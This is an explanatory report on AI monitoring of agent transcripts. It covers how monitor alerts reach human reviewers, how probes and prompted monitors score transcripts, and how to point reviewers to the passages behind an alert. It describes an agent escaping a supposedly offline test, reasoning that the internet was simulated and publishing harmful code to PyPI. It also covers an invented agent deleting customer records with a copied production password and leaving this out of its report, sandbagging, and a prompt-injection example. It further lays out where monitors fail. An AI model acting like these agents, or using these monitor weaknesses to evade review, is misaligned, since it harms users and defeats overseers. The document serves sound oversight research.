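# Pointing Human Reviewers to the Passages That Triggered an AI Monitor's Alert

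## How alerts from AI monitors reach human reviewers

Companies that give real work to AI agents record what each agent does and use other AI systems, called monitors, to check those records for trouble. When a record looks suspicious enough, the monitor alerts a human reviewer, who decides whether anything went wrong. Some alerts include a highlight, quotation or reference that directs the reviewer to the relevant part of the record, while others include little more than a score or label.

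In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, said it knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about how they monitor the AI agents they use internally. Most public detail about how alerts reach reviewers therefore comes from those two companies' own documents.

### What a transcript contains

An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, with access to tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its transcript is the full record of one run: its starting instructions, the reasoning it wrote before acting, each tool call and result, and any messages to people or other agents. Tool results take up much of the space. A single command can return a whole file, a web page or several hundred lines of error log, and an agent that fails at something often tries again with small changes,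 adding another call and result each time. Transluce, a research lab that makes software for analysing transcripts, reports that a transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Tokens are the units a language model reads and writes, usually short words or pieces of longer ones.

One published case shows how long a transcript can be. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The transcript of one model, Claude Mythos 5, contains about 1,880 actions. The model reached the open internet at action 30. Between actions 60 and 69 it decided to upload a package of harmful code to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most of their Python software. Around action 1,400 it published one, which outside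 machines then installed. It spent most of the actions in between trying to register email accounts and find a phone number.

### Two kinds of monitor

The more familiar kind of monitor is a prompted language model. It receives instructions about what to look for, followed by all or part of the transcript, and returns a verdict or a suspicion score, often from 0 to 100. Some monitors read only the agent's actions, some only its reasoning, and some both. The score may cover the whole run or a single step. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage by agents, had its text-reading monitors score individual steps.

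The other common kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier that computes a score from a language model's internal numbers rather than from the text itself. As the model processes a transcript, each of its layers computes a long list of these numbers for every token, and they carry a good deal of information about what the model is doing. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) uses logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. One of the study's probes uses the numbers at the last token of the agent's input, so it produces a score before the agent starts writing. Another scores every token of the agent's private reasoning and keeps only the highest value.

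Probes need little extra compute because, as *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes, they use the forward pass of the agent's own model (the computation that produces its next token) and don't require a separate classifier. Companies can therefore run a probe all the time and use a monitor that needs more compute only where the probe reacts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls this a cascade.

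Probes are cheap, and they can outperform monitors that read text. In one of its two test settings, *Telling FIBS* saved money by having outside language models score only every fourth step and the last, while the probes scored every step. On the steps that both had scored, the study's main probe caught more sabotage than any of the text-reading monitors when each could wrongly flag 1% of harmless steps. However, a probe outputs only numbers, while a prompted model can be asked to quote the passage that triggered its alert and give its reasons. Probes also need access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a closed model can't use them.

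### From score to decision

Some traffic never gets a score. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two monitors for the agents its staff use. One reads only what the agent writes and covers the most common agent programs without sampling. The other also reads the agent's input. It samples a quarter of the exchanges in which those common programs make tool calls that act on something, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Because long runs contain many exchanges, most of them have at least one exchange sampled.

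A monitor's score becomes an alert when it crosses a threshold. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to choose that threshold. Developers run the monitor on harmless transcripts and, because reviewers' time is scarce, limit the share that may be sent to a person. They then set the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds. With 1,000 harmless transcripts and a limit of 1%, it is the score that ten of them exceed. Among monitors that stay within the limit, the best is the one that flags the largest number of harmful transcripts.

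Four terms describe how well this works, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a real problem. The monitor raises 100 alerts, 15 of them for transcripts with a real problem.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | An alert about a harmless transcript | 85 alerts |
| False negative | A real problem that raised no alert | 5 transcripts |
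| Recall | The share of real problems that the monitor catches | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Alert precision | The share of alerts that turn out to be real problems | 15 of 100, or 15% |

This monitor wrongly flags fewer than 1% of the harmless transcripts, but its reviewers would still find nothing wrong in 85 of every 100 alerts they open.

Companies therefore put another filter between the threshold and the reviewer. At Anthropic, a second stage removes common sources of false positives and discards 95% of the flags raised by the monitor that reads both input and output. A tool then summarises the rest and brings the most worrying actions to researchers, who read roughly 50 runs a week. OpenAI sorts alerts as well as filtering them. According to the trade outlet IT Brief UK, its monitor for internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and assigns a category and severity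 level before alerting staff.

Each filter can also discard a true alert. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four of them, though five is too few to estimate a rate. Anthropic also reported two real incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrated on a narrower set of high-risk behaviours. GovAI has asked companies to publish how many of their test attacks reach human review, and how many of those the reviewers then escalate.

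The last reviewer in the chain either escalates the alert or dismisses it. At Anthropic, escalation begins with a report on the company's internal chat, after which staff decide how thoroughly to investigate. They may reverse what the agent did, search for similar actions elsewhere, patch a security hole or change how the company trains later models. A dismissed alert gets no further investigation, and reviewers sometimes dismiss alerts that were right. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that reviewers had approved some training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) after automated monitors flagged them, because they mistook the flags for false positives. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use longer. Those flags concerned training tasks rather than agents at work, so the case shows only that reviewers make this mistake,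 and the company did not publish how often.

### Review afterwards and approval beforehand

Every step in this chain happens after the agent has acted, an arrangement engineers call offline or asynchronous monitoring. A reviewer who reads that an agent has deleted a database can no longer prevent the deletion. Anthropic accepts that review after the fact is the wrong safeguard for actions no one can undo. It suits damage that people can repair, and cases in which the benefit of catching a misbehaving model once outweighs the harm from that one action.

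The alternative is to hold an action until someone approves it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's programming agent asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users tire of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but the company took the figure as a sign that users were approving out of habit, and on several plans it moved the routine checking to an automatic classifier.

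Some systems fall between the two. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a service that watches customers' agents, explains that the monitor works asynchronously but can stop a conversation once it finds a possible problem. The action may already have finished by then, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it, so OpenAI still advises human approval for consequential actions. Anthropic built a stricter version for its security tests after the break-ins. A classifier watches for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the tool call before it can run and cause harm, ends the task and alerts a person, who then reviews the case.

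A reviewer who is asked to approve an action sees it on the screen but may not know enough of the history to judge it, while a reviewer who checks afterwards has the whole history but has to find the action in it.

### Finding the passage

When a monitor gives only a score for a whole run, such as 95, reviewers know that something is probably wrong but not where. Two hundred thousand tokens of ordinary English are about 150,000 words, which take ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. Nobody reads logs that fast or that patiently, so reviewers skim and search for likely words. They can also use transcript-analysis software such as Transluce's Docent or the scanner in UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. Once they find the right lines, judging them may take a few minutes.

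Alerts in use today can contain little detail. OpenAI lets customer organisations receive them for agents running through its programming interface, its coding tool Codex and ChatGPT. For the programming interface, the first notice contains only an identification number, which the customer's software uses to fetch the alert. According to OpenAI, the alert may include a reason, but this only describes a category and is sometimes missing. The alert also identifies the request and response concerned, so a reviewer can find the relevant place in the customer's own records. The reviewer must still work out which words or tool call there triggered the alert, and whether the explanation lies many steps earlier.

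A span is a continuous stretch of a transcript, anything from a few words to several steps. A pointer is anything that directs the reviewer to a span, such as a highlight, quotation, message number or link. OpenAI's response identifier is a coarse pointer. A pointer can only help if the monitor raises an alert. When Anthropic ran its newer offline monitors over the incident transcripts, they raised no alert on the Mythos 5 run because they relied on the agent's own written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

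Suppose a monitor had flagged the run. At action 81, the model wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's defences against bots looked like the real internet. At action 82, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real users, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. The upload came more than 1,300 actions later. A reviewer sent to action 81 would see evidence that the system was real. One who read only the end of action 82 might well accept the excuse, much as the monitors did, and close the alert. One sent to the upload would see the harm but not the reasoning that led to it.

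Whether pointers are useful therefore depends on two questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether a monitor can point to the passage the reviewer needs, which may not be the one that triggered the alert. The second is whether reviewers judge better when it does, or just read the marked lines and accept the alert.

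## What it means for a passage to have triggered an alert

A reviewer who asks which passage set off an alert could mean any of four things:

- the trigger span, which is the text that pushed the monitor's score over its threshold
- the evidence span, which is the text a person needs in order to decide whether the alert is justified
- the origin step, which is the earliest agent action from which the bad outcome followed
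- the harm step, which is the action that does the damage

All four may be the same few lines in a short transcript, but in a long one they can be hundreds of steps apart, as the reasoning and the upload were in the Mythos 5 run.

### A run of 400 steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove old test accounts from a staging database, a practice copy that customers never see. At step 40, the agent reads in the project's instructions that nobody may touch the production database, the one customers use, without approval from the database team. At step 112, while searching old configuration files for the staging password, it finds a production password and copies it into the clean-up script it is writing. At step 305, it runs the script, which deletes 12,000 rows of customer records. At step 390, it reports that the clean-up succeeded and doesn't mention production.

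The harm step is 305. The origin step is 112, because the deletion followed from the password in the script. Step 40 can't be the origin, since the agent did nothing wrong by reading a rule.

The evidence span covers several separate steps. Step 305 by itself shows a script deleting rows, which is what the user asked for. The reviewer needs step 112 to see that the script pointed at production, and step 40 to see that this broke a rule. The evidence also includes anything that counts against the alert. If the database team had approved the change at step 250, the reviewer would need that message too, because it would clear the agent.

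The trigger span depends on the monitor. In the same transcript, a probe for credential theft might cross its threshold at step 112, a monitor that reads only tool calls might react at step 305, and one that compares the agent's reports with its actions might react at step 390. Each would be right to raise an alert, but a faithful pointer from each would send the reviewer to a different passage. Researchers therefore can't publish transcripts with trigger spans that apply to every monitor, and have to measure the spans separately for each one.

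| The reviewer's question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Why did the monitor raise this alert? | Trigger span: step 112, 305 or 390, depending on the monitor |
| Did the agent break a rule? | Evidence span: steps 40, 112 and 305 together |
| What should we change so that it doesn't happen again? | Origin step: 112 |
| What did we lose, and can we restore it? | Harm step: 305 |
| Did the agent leave it out of its report? | Evidence span for a different charge: steps 305 and 390 together |

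### How far apart the steps lie in real runs

Most measurements come from agents that failed at a task, not agents that did harm. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In each run, annotators marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. When one agent gave another a faulty instruction and the second simply carried it out, they marked the instruction. Half of the marked steps came at least 48 steps before the end of the run, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed the marked step.

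*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks three moments in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median steps for these moments were about 7, 12 and 16, respectively. A pointer to the first error message would therefore tend to direct reviewers to a step well after the mistake.

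Human annotators also often mark a step later than the one where the error began. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model trace 95 failed runs back to the earliest faulty step. For 88 of them, people had marked the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. In 37 of those 88, the model identified an earlier step than people had, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the marked step only acted on it.

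In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript also contained text that contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 32 of those, the text appeared before the agent went wrong, like the rule at step 40. A reviewer who starts at the origin and reads forward may therefore miss evidence that came earlier. These runs were question-answering and programming exercises, and almost none of them touched an outside system, so they show how errors carry forward through a transcript but provide little evidence of how soon harm follows.

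### How researchers define the steps

Researchers who train monitors to stop agents in time mark harm more directly. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, mark three points in every unsafe run:

- The signal is the earliest agent action that shows concrete intent or preparation for what follows.
- The boundary is the earliest action that is itself unsafe, even if the agent only attempts it.
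- The harm step is the earliest action that makes an irreversible change, leaks something or otherwise does the damage.

The points may coincide, but they always follow the order t_signal ≤ t_boundary ≤ t_harm. The monitor should let the agent continue before the signal, ask a question between the signal and the boundary, and stop the agent at any point from the boundary up to the harm step.

In the invented run, the signal is step 112 and the harm step is 305. The boundary is harder to place because the labelling instructions exclude harmless information gathering but include actions that materially enable the harm, and copying a password into a script lies somewhere between the two. Step 40 gets no mark because only the agent's own actions can be marked. Gu and colleagues handle such text separately, with a field in their monitor's verdict that cites the earliest record supporting that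 verdict.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into rounds, each made up of an agent's action and the response to it. It marks the first precursor round, which is the earliest with a clear and specific sign of risk, and the trigger round, which is the first in which harm happens or becomes unavoidable. Despite its name, the trigger round is close to the harm step and has nothing to do with what set off a monitor. Because a round includes the response, a precursor can be something the agent only read. In one example, the precursor is a warning that some files carry a critical-asset tag, and the trigger is the agent's command to delete them without confirmation. An annotator applying this rule to the invented run could argue that the precursor is step 112 or even step 40. The precursor must also come in an earlier round than the trigger, so the scheme doesn't cover a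 run whose first suspicious action is also the harmful one.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) marks a single key failure step in a web agent's failed run. This is the first critical error that the agent doesn't later correct and that is associated with the final failure. In one run, the agent had to set a due date in January 2030. The key failure step was step 8, where the agent clicked the button for the previous month instead of opening the list of years. It still hadn't recovered when the run reached its 30-step limit. Pan and colleagues don't claim that recovery was impossible after step 8.

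A key failure step is much like an origin step, but it exists only when the task fails. If the agent in the invented run had then cleaned the staging database as well, it would have completed its task. The run would have no key failure step, even though the customer records would still be lost.

Annotators need to know how a run ended before they can mark a key failure step. *CORA* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, has annotators judge each proposed action from only the user's goal, the current screen and the action itself. These labels suit someone who must approve an action before it happens, but a reviewer who reads the transcript afterwards has no reason to ignore the ending.

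Researchers also disagree about whether a step must cause harm to count as the harm step. If the database had rejected the deletion at step 305, Gu and colleagues would still mark that step, because they count attempts at irreversible actions. *AgentDoG2* (2026) records the agent's actions separately from their outcomes, so a blocked action can be a failure without harm. Writing an unauthorised rule into the agent's long-term memory counts as a failure immediately, even if the rule takes effect only in a later session. The harm step is then in another transcript, which the reviewer may not have open.

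### How far annotators agree

These definitions are of little use if two careful people apply the same one and pick different steps. Three more studies compared annotators. *TrajAudit* (2026) had two people look for the earliest decisive error in runs of coding agents. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) had three experienced developers find where teams of agents went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 30 failed coding runs to a software engineer and to Claude Opus 5.5. In the table, kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

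| Study | What annotators marked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Key failure step | Human and model within one step in 80.0% of 150 runs |
| Sun and colleagues | Precursor and trigger rounds, type of risk | Kappa 0.756 between two models; people agreed with the final labels in 90.4% of cases |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three moments of failure and related labels | Kappa 0.78 to 0.94 between two people |
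| *TrajAudit* | Earliest decisive error | Kappa 0.78 between two people |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Decisive failure step | Alpha 0.64 among three people |
| Shen and colleagues | First mistake | Human and model on the same step in 15 of 30 runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Earliest unrepaired decisive error | Two people on the same step in 40.3% of 310 pairs |

The higher figures come from easier conditions. The runs in Sun and colleagues' collection were short, and the model that wrote them had instructions to move from normal work to a warning sign to a dangerous action, so each run was designed to contain the points to be found. Both of Zhao and colleagues' annotators started from the same draft by a language model, which probably made their answers more similar. Gu and colleagues used one model to propose labels and another to check them, so it is unclear whether people would choose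 the same steps.

In Zhang and colleagues' collection, the closest match to a 400-step transcript, 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Automated methods do worse than one would expect from that figure, as a later section describes. A pointer to one exact origin step in a long run is therefore more precise than the judgments of the people who would have to check it. *OpenClawBench* (2026) lets its annotators mark a broader span when no single step fits, and a monitor could do the same.

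Agreement also doesn't prove that the annotators are right. Shen and colleagues tested this by restarting coding agents from many points in their failed runs and counting how often they succeeded. A step's share of responsibility is the drop in the chance of success at that step, divided by the chance of success at the start of the run. If an agent starts with a 60% chance of success and one step cuts it from 60% to 10%, that step's share is 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%.

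Four frontier models read 47 of these failed runs and marked 162 first mistakes. At 107 of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. The software engineer did little better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 marked steps that the researchers tested. Readers seem to pick out steps that look wrong, whether or not those steps lower the agent's chance of success. But the method took an average of 331 restarts per run, and it only works in environments that researchers can rewind, which rules out a production database.

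### Where the definitions break down

Some harm comes only from many actions taken together. Suppose an agent is allowed to look up a customer's address when it needs one, and it does so 3,000 times in a night. No single lookup breaks a rule, but together they copy the customer list. If the monitor's score crosses the threshold at lookup 500, that lookup is in one sense the trigger, but it is no different from lookup 499. The useful pointer here gives the reviewer the number of lookups and a few examples.

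Researchers have dealt with such runs in different ways. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) considers malicious tasks in which every step may contribute to the attack. It marks only the steps that carry out the attack, because marking every step as harmful would confuse the aim of the task with the harm in each action. It also warns that the unmarked steps aren't necessarily safe, since treating the preparation as harmless would understate the risk. *BraveGuard* (2026) labels the whole run and adds a short rationale that names the commands and connections behind the verdict. *DreamGuard* (2026) also keeps the whole-run label when the transcript supports no reliable boundary, and excludes that run from its timing tests. *HINTBench* (2026) asks models to list every step that breaks a constraint, which is closer to what a reviewer of the 3,000 lookups would want.

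When a report leaves something out, there is no text for the omission that a monitor could highlight. The report at step 390 of the invented run may contain no false sentence. The reviewer can see what is wrong with it only by comparing it with the deletion at step 305, so the pointer has to show both. Gu and colleagues treat a final report as unsafe only if its own content does harm, so under their rule the harm step remains 305, though they also have a category for reports that leave out an important outcome.

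Skipped checks are somewhat easier to mark. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, an agent tries to link a bank card, the system asks for a verification code, and the agent tries to continue without it. The request shows where the missing action should have been. Monitors still do badly on runs with skipped checks or bypassed safety locks. None of the 16 models tested both stopped the agent in time and named the specific risk in more than 32.6% of them. If the requirement appears only in a company handbook, no highlight in the transcript can show it, so the alert has to state the rule.

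Harmless text can trigger an alert by quoting harmful text. For example, an agent might open a web page that contains a hidden instruction to email out all passwords, refuse to follow it, and quote it in a warning to its user. If the quoted words trigger the alert, a pointer to them is faithful, but showing them alone would mislead the reviewer, who also needs to see the refusal. Both Gu and colleagues and *AgentDoG2* count such a run as safe, so it has no origin step or harm step to find.

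A monitor can also correctly flag a run for the wrong reason. In a flight-booking run from Sun and colleagues, the problem was a mismatched name that appeared in round 6, but a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, stopped the agent in round 2, at an ordinary booking page. A reviewer sent to that page would find nothing wrong and might dismiss the alert, even though the run would have caused trouble later.

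The last difficulty arises when either of two passages would have been enough on its own. Suppose that at step 350 of the invented run the agent also posts the production password on a public forum. The monitor would still raise its alert if either the deletion or the forum post alone were removed from the transcript. If a passage is a trigger only when the alert would not have happened without it, then neither passage triggered the alert, which can't be right. A later section covers methods that divide the credit between them.

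Failures with more than one cause are common enough to matter. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 26 of their 95 runs. In *AgentEval* (2026), separate earlier failures that met at a single step accounted for 41% of the cases in which its method named the wrong root cause. *TrajAudit* had annotators write corrected versions of the steps they had marked. It treats the result as support for a step being *a* cause of the failure, but not as proof that it was the only one.

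Most of the definitions above select only the earliest qualifying step, which in the invented run is the deletion. A reviewer who is shown only the deletion, and then learns that the database team had approved it, will close the alert while the password is still on the forum.

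## Scoring a transcript piece by piece

The simplest way for a monitor to locate a problem is to score parts of the transcript separately and report the part with the highest score. The monitor then doesn't have to search for the trigger span, because that part's score set off the alert by crossing the threshold. In the invented 400-step run, a monitor that scored the deletion at step 305 highest would send the reviewer there. Developers have to decide how large the parts should be and how much of the surrounding transcript the monitor may use to score each one.

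### Chunks and single steps

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes chunking as breaking a transcript into smaller units for analysis. A chunk can be one type of content, such as the tool calls, or one period of the run. A single tool call is enough to spot a timeout, but an inconsistency between two parts of a conversation shows up only in the full context.

The crudest method is to split the transcript into chunks of a fixed number of messages. In a small experiment, GPT-4.1 mini scored 553 agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens, both whole and in chunks of 20 messages. Some of the transcripts showed sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs worse than it can. In the chunked version, each transcript received the score of its highest-scoring chunk. Chunking caught about 93% of the partial solutions that the whole reading had missed, 86% of the cases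 in which the agent imitated a weaker model, and 45% of the refusals. It raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts. Both methods missed all 70 transcripts in two other categories. Nobody checked whether the highest-scoring chunk contained the deception, so the result supports using chunks to detect sandbagging but not yet to show reviewers where it occurs.

Fixed cuts also separate related evidence. In the invented run, a chunk that contains the deletion at step 305 would leave out the production password at step 112. Overlapping the chunks helps when related steps are close together, but not when they are 193 steps apart.

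Single steps are a more natural unit, and a monitor can score one step without ignoring the earlier ones. After each tool call, *Telling FIBS* inserted a question to the agent, such as whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for. The researchers filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the agent's answer, and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers as the step's score. The subtraction removes anything in the context that raises both scores equally. In one example run, the score crossed the threshold at the step where the agent began its hidden task. However, the researchers counted every step from that point on as a positive case, so the overall results don't show how often the first crossing comes at the right step. On the longer runs, the general question caused false positives, and they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

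A monitor can also use a high-scoring step as the start of a search. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) uses a gate that picks out risky actions and a language model that inspects only those. In its simulated example, a phishing email contains planted instructions, and several agents pass the instructions along until one adds the sender to a list of trusted addresses. The gate selects that edit, and the language model traces it back to the email. A reviewer would then have both the harmful action and its source, if the gate picks the right action.

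### Scoring every token

Probes can work at a much finer scale. A linear probe repeats the weighted sum of logistic regression at every token t, where h_t is the list of the model's internal numbers at one layer, w is the list of learned weights and b is a constant:

score at token t = sigmoid(w · h_t + b)

Here w · h_t is the weighted sum. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any total z into a value between 0 and 1. A total of −3 gives about 0.05, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. Colouring each token by its score produces a heatmap of the text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this heatmap as a by-product of scoring every token before averaging.

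To decide whether to raise an alert, the monitor has to combine the token scores into one, a step called pooling. The two obvious choices are the maximum and the average. Suppose a transcript has 100,000 tokens, of which 50 score 0.99 and the rest 0.01. The maximum is 0.99, but the average is about 0.0105, almost the same as for a transcript with no suspicious tokens.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on prompts that asked Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes below only on short prompts but tested them on both short and long ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

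| How the probe combines token scores | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Sum of the maximums of 20 separate scores | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts. The probe with 20 maximums caught them all but also flagged most of the harmless long prompts. Its maximums may come from 20 different places, which would leave a reviewer with no single passage to read. The ten-token window did much better, and its highest-scoring window is a short passage that can be highlighted for the reviewer.

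*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found averaging to be among the best methods, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) got its best results by reading only the last token, on texts of at most 512 tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the last token reached 0.952, the maximum 0.885 and the average 0.853. A probe that always reads the last token can't show which passage triggered the alert, so the most accurate detector may be a poor guide for reviewers.

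### Why the peak can come late

A language model processes text from left to right, so its activity at one token can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that this activity contains compressed information about the earlier text. Evidence can therefore build up over a sentence, and the score may peak on the last word or the closing bracket of a command. In an example from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, the score starts near zero and climbs during a harmful request, crossing the threshold only after much of the request has been processed.

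Some probes add a further delay by averaging each token's total with the totals just before it, which stops one odd token from raising an alert. Suppose the totals jump from −4 to +4 at the first harmful token and stay there, and the probe averages over ten tokens. After five harmful tokens the average is 0, so the score passes 0.5 only at the sixth. Highlighting only the peak could miss the words that caused it, so an interface would do better to also mark some of the text before the peak.

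The training method also limits what a reviewer can infer from a peak in the scores. For the probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a language model divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk harmful or safe. Training then gave the most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk. In the extreme version, only the highest-scoring token counts. This teaches the probe to score high somewhere in a harmful chunk, but not at any particular word.

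The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. The researchers set both to flag at most 5% of harmless validation runs. A chunk counted as caught if any token in it scored high enough. Since a chunk could include both a harmful tool call and the reasoning that led to it, an alert during the reasoning also counted as a catch. These figures are good evidence that the probe finds the right chunk, but reviewers should treat the exact token as a rough guide.

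### Labels for individual tokens

Training a probe to mark the right words requires word-level labels, which are hard to get. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built FineHarm, a collection of about 29,000 prompts and replies with every token labeled harmful or harmless. They first looked for words whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and its version without safety training. They also asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. Neither method gave reasonable labels when they checked by hand.

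Li and colleagues label a word harmful if it is a noun, verb or adjective in a sentence that a language model has judged harmful. Other words, such as prepositions, don't get the harmful label, and neither does any word in a harmless sentence. By this rule, about a third of the words in the harmful replies get the harmful label. An innocent noun in a harmful sentence gets the same label as the word that makes the sentence harmful, so the labels are in effect sentence labels with the small words removed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may miss subtler ways in which meaning and context make a reply harmful.

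The Streaming Content Monitor, trained on these labels, reads a chatbot's reply as it is written and stops it once k tokens have scored above a threshold. Raising k increased the share of stops that were justified from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%. On average, the monitor needed to read only the first 18% of a harmful reply. Because it stops at the k-th suspicious token, a pointer for reviewers should go back to the first.

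Training on unfinished text made a large difference. Li and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on complete replies and had it judge the unfinished reply after every token. It cleared only 63% of harmless replies, compared with 98% for the Streaming Content Monitor. Developers who run a whole-transcript monitor on fragments can expect some increase in false alarms too. However, FineHarm contains chatbot replies, and an agent's harmful action may be an ordinary command run in the wrong place, without any harmful words.

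### More pieces, more false alarms

Every additional piece is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each piece of a harmless transcript has the same probability f of setting off the monitor, and the pieces are independent. One piece stays below the threshold with probability 1 − f, and all n pieces do so with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

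With f = 0.1% and n = 400, this is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%. A harmless run of 1,880 actions, the number in the Mythos 5 transcript, would set off the monitor about 85% of the time. If each of the invented company's 9,980 harmless transcripts had 400 steps, the company would face about 3,300 false alerts, compared with 85 in the earlier example. To limit false alerts to 1% of these transcripts, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 40,000.

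The steps in a real transcript aren't independent. An authorised security test can look suspicious from beginning to end, so its false alarms cluster in one transcript, and fewer transcripts are affected than the formula predicts. However the steps are related, the probability of at least one false alarm in a transcript can't exceed n × f, which is 40% here.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by setting the threshold on whole harmless transcripts, each scored by its highest-scoring piece. This works only if those transcripts are as long as the ones the monitor will be used on. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, for example, the false alarm rate of the probe with 20 maximums rose from about 1% on short prompts to 82% on long ones. A higher threshold also makes the monitor miss more real problems.

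Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested step-by-step reading in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They had eight language models look for the first false step in each of 237 numbered solutions to hard physics questions. In the stepwise condition, a monitor saw the solution only up to the current step and judged that step. Any step judged false flagged the whole solution, and the earliest such step was taken as the location of the first error. Specificity, the share of sound solutions that a monitor left unflagged, ranged from 0.178 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.967 for Claude Fable 5.

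Most of the spread in scores comes from differences between the two monitors rather than from accumulated false alarms. The monitors still differed widely when they read whole solutions, scoring 0.078 and 0.961. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged almost everything whether it read whole solutions or pieces.

Even the best error rate could produce many false alarms for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. The flawed solutions had a median length of 10 to 12.5 steps. If the sound ones had about ten, a 400-step run would be 40 times as long, and a monitor with Fable 5's error rate would leave only 0.967^40, or about 26%, of harmless runs unflagged. This is only a rough estimate, because checking physics differs from checking agents.

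The eight monitors also located errors less accurately with stepwise reading. On average, they found the exact first error in 19.6% of flawed solutions, compared with 26.1% with whole reading, and missed 42.2% of flawed solutions altogether, compared with 38.3%. Yeadon and colleagues caution that the stepwise condition changed several things at once, including hiding the later steps. A mistake is often easier to recognise once its consequences appear, but a monitor that must judge each step as it happens can't see them yet.

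### Reading everything at once

The alternative is to give a monitor the whole transcript, which many current models can accept. Martin and Roger tested this in *Classifier Context Rot* with transcripts of coding agents, which often exceed 500,000 tokens. They took transcripts in which an agent did something subtly dangerous and added 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before the dangerous action. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than when the same actions appeared on their own.

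The actions hadn't changed, so the extra text must have caused the misses. Periodic reminders of what to look for recovered some of them, as did checking the transcript repeatedly as it grew. Newer models have since replaced all three models, and the exact ratios may no longer hold. But as Martin and Roger warned, a monitor's results on short transcripts probably still overstate how well it does on long ones.

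Length can also lead a monitor to give harmless transcripts high suspicion scores. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) lengthened transcripts of an agent that makes bank transfers for a user by adding harmless email and file searches. It then compared the average suspicion scores, from 1 to 5, for malicious runs and matching harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the difference almost disappeared beyond 50,000 tokens. In some conditions, monitors gave the harmless runs higher scores.

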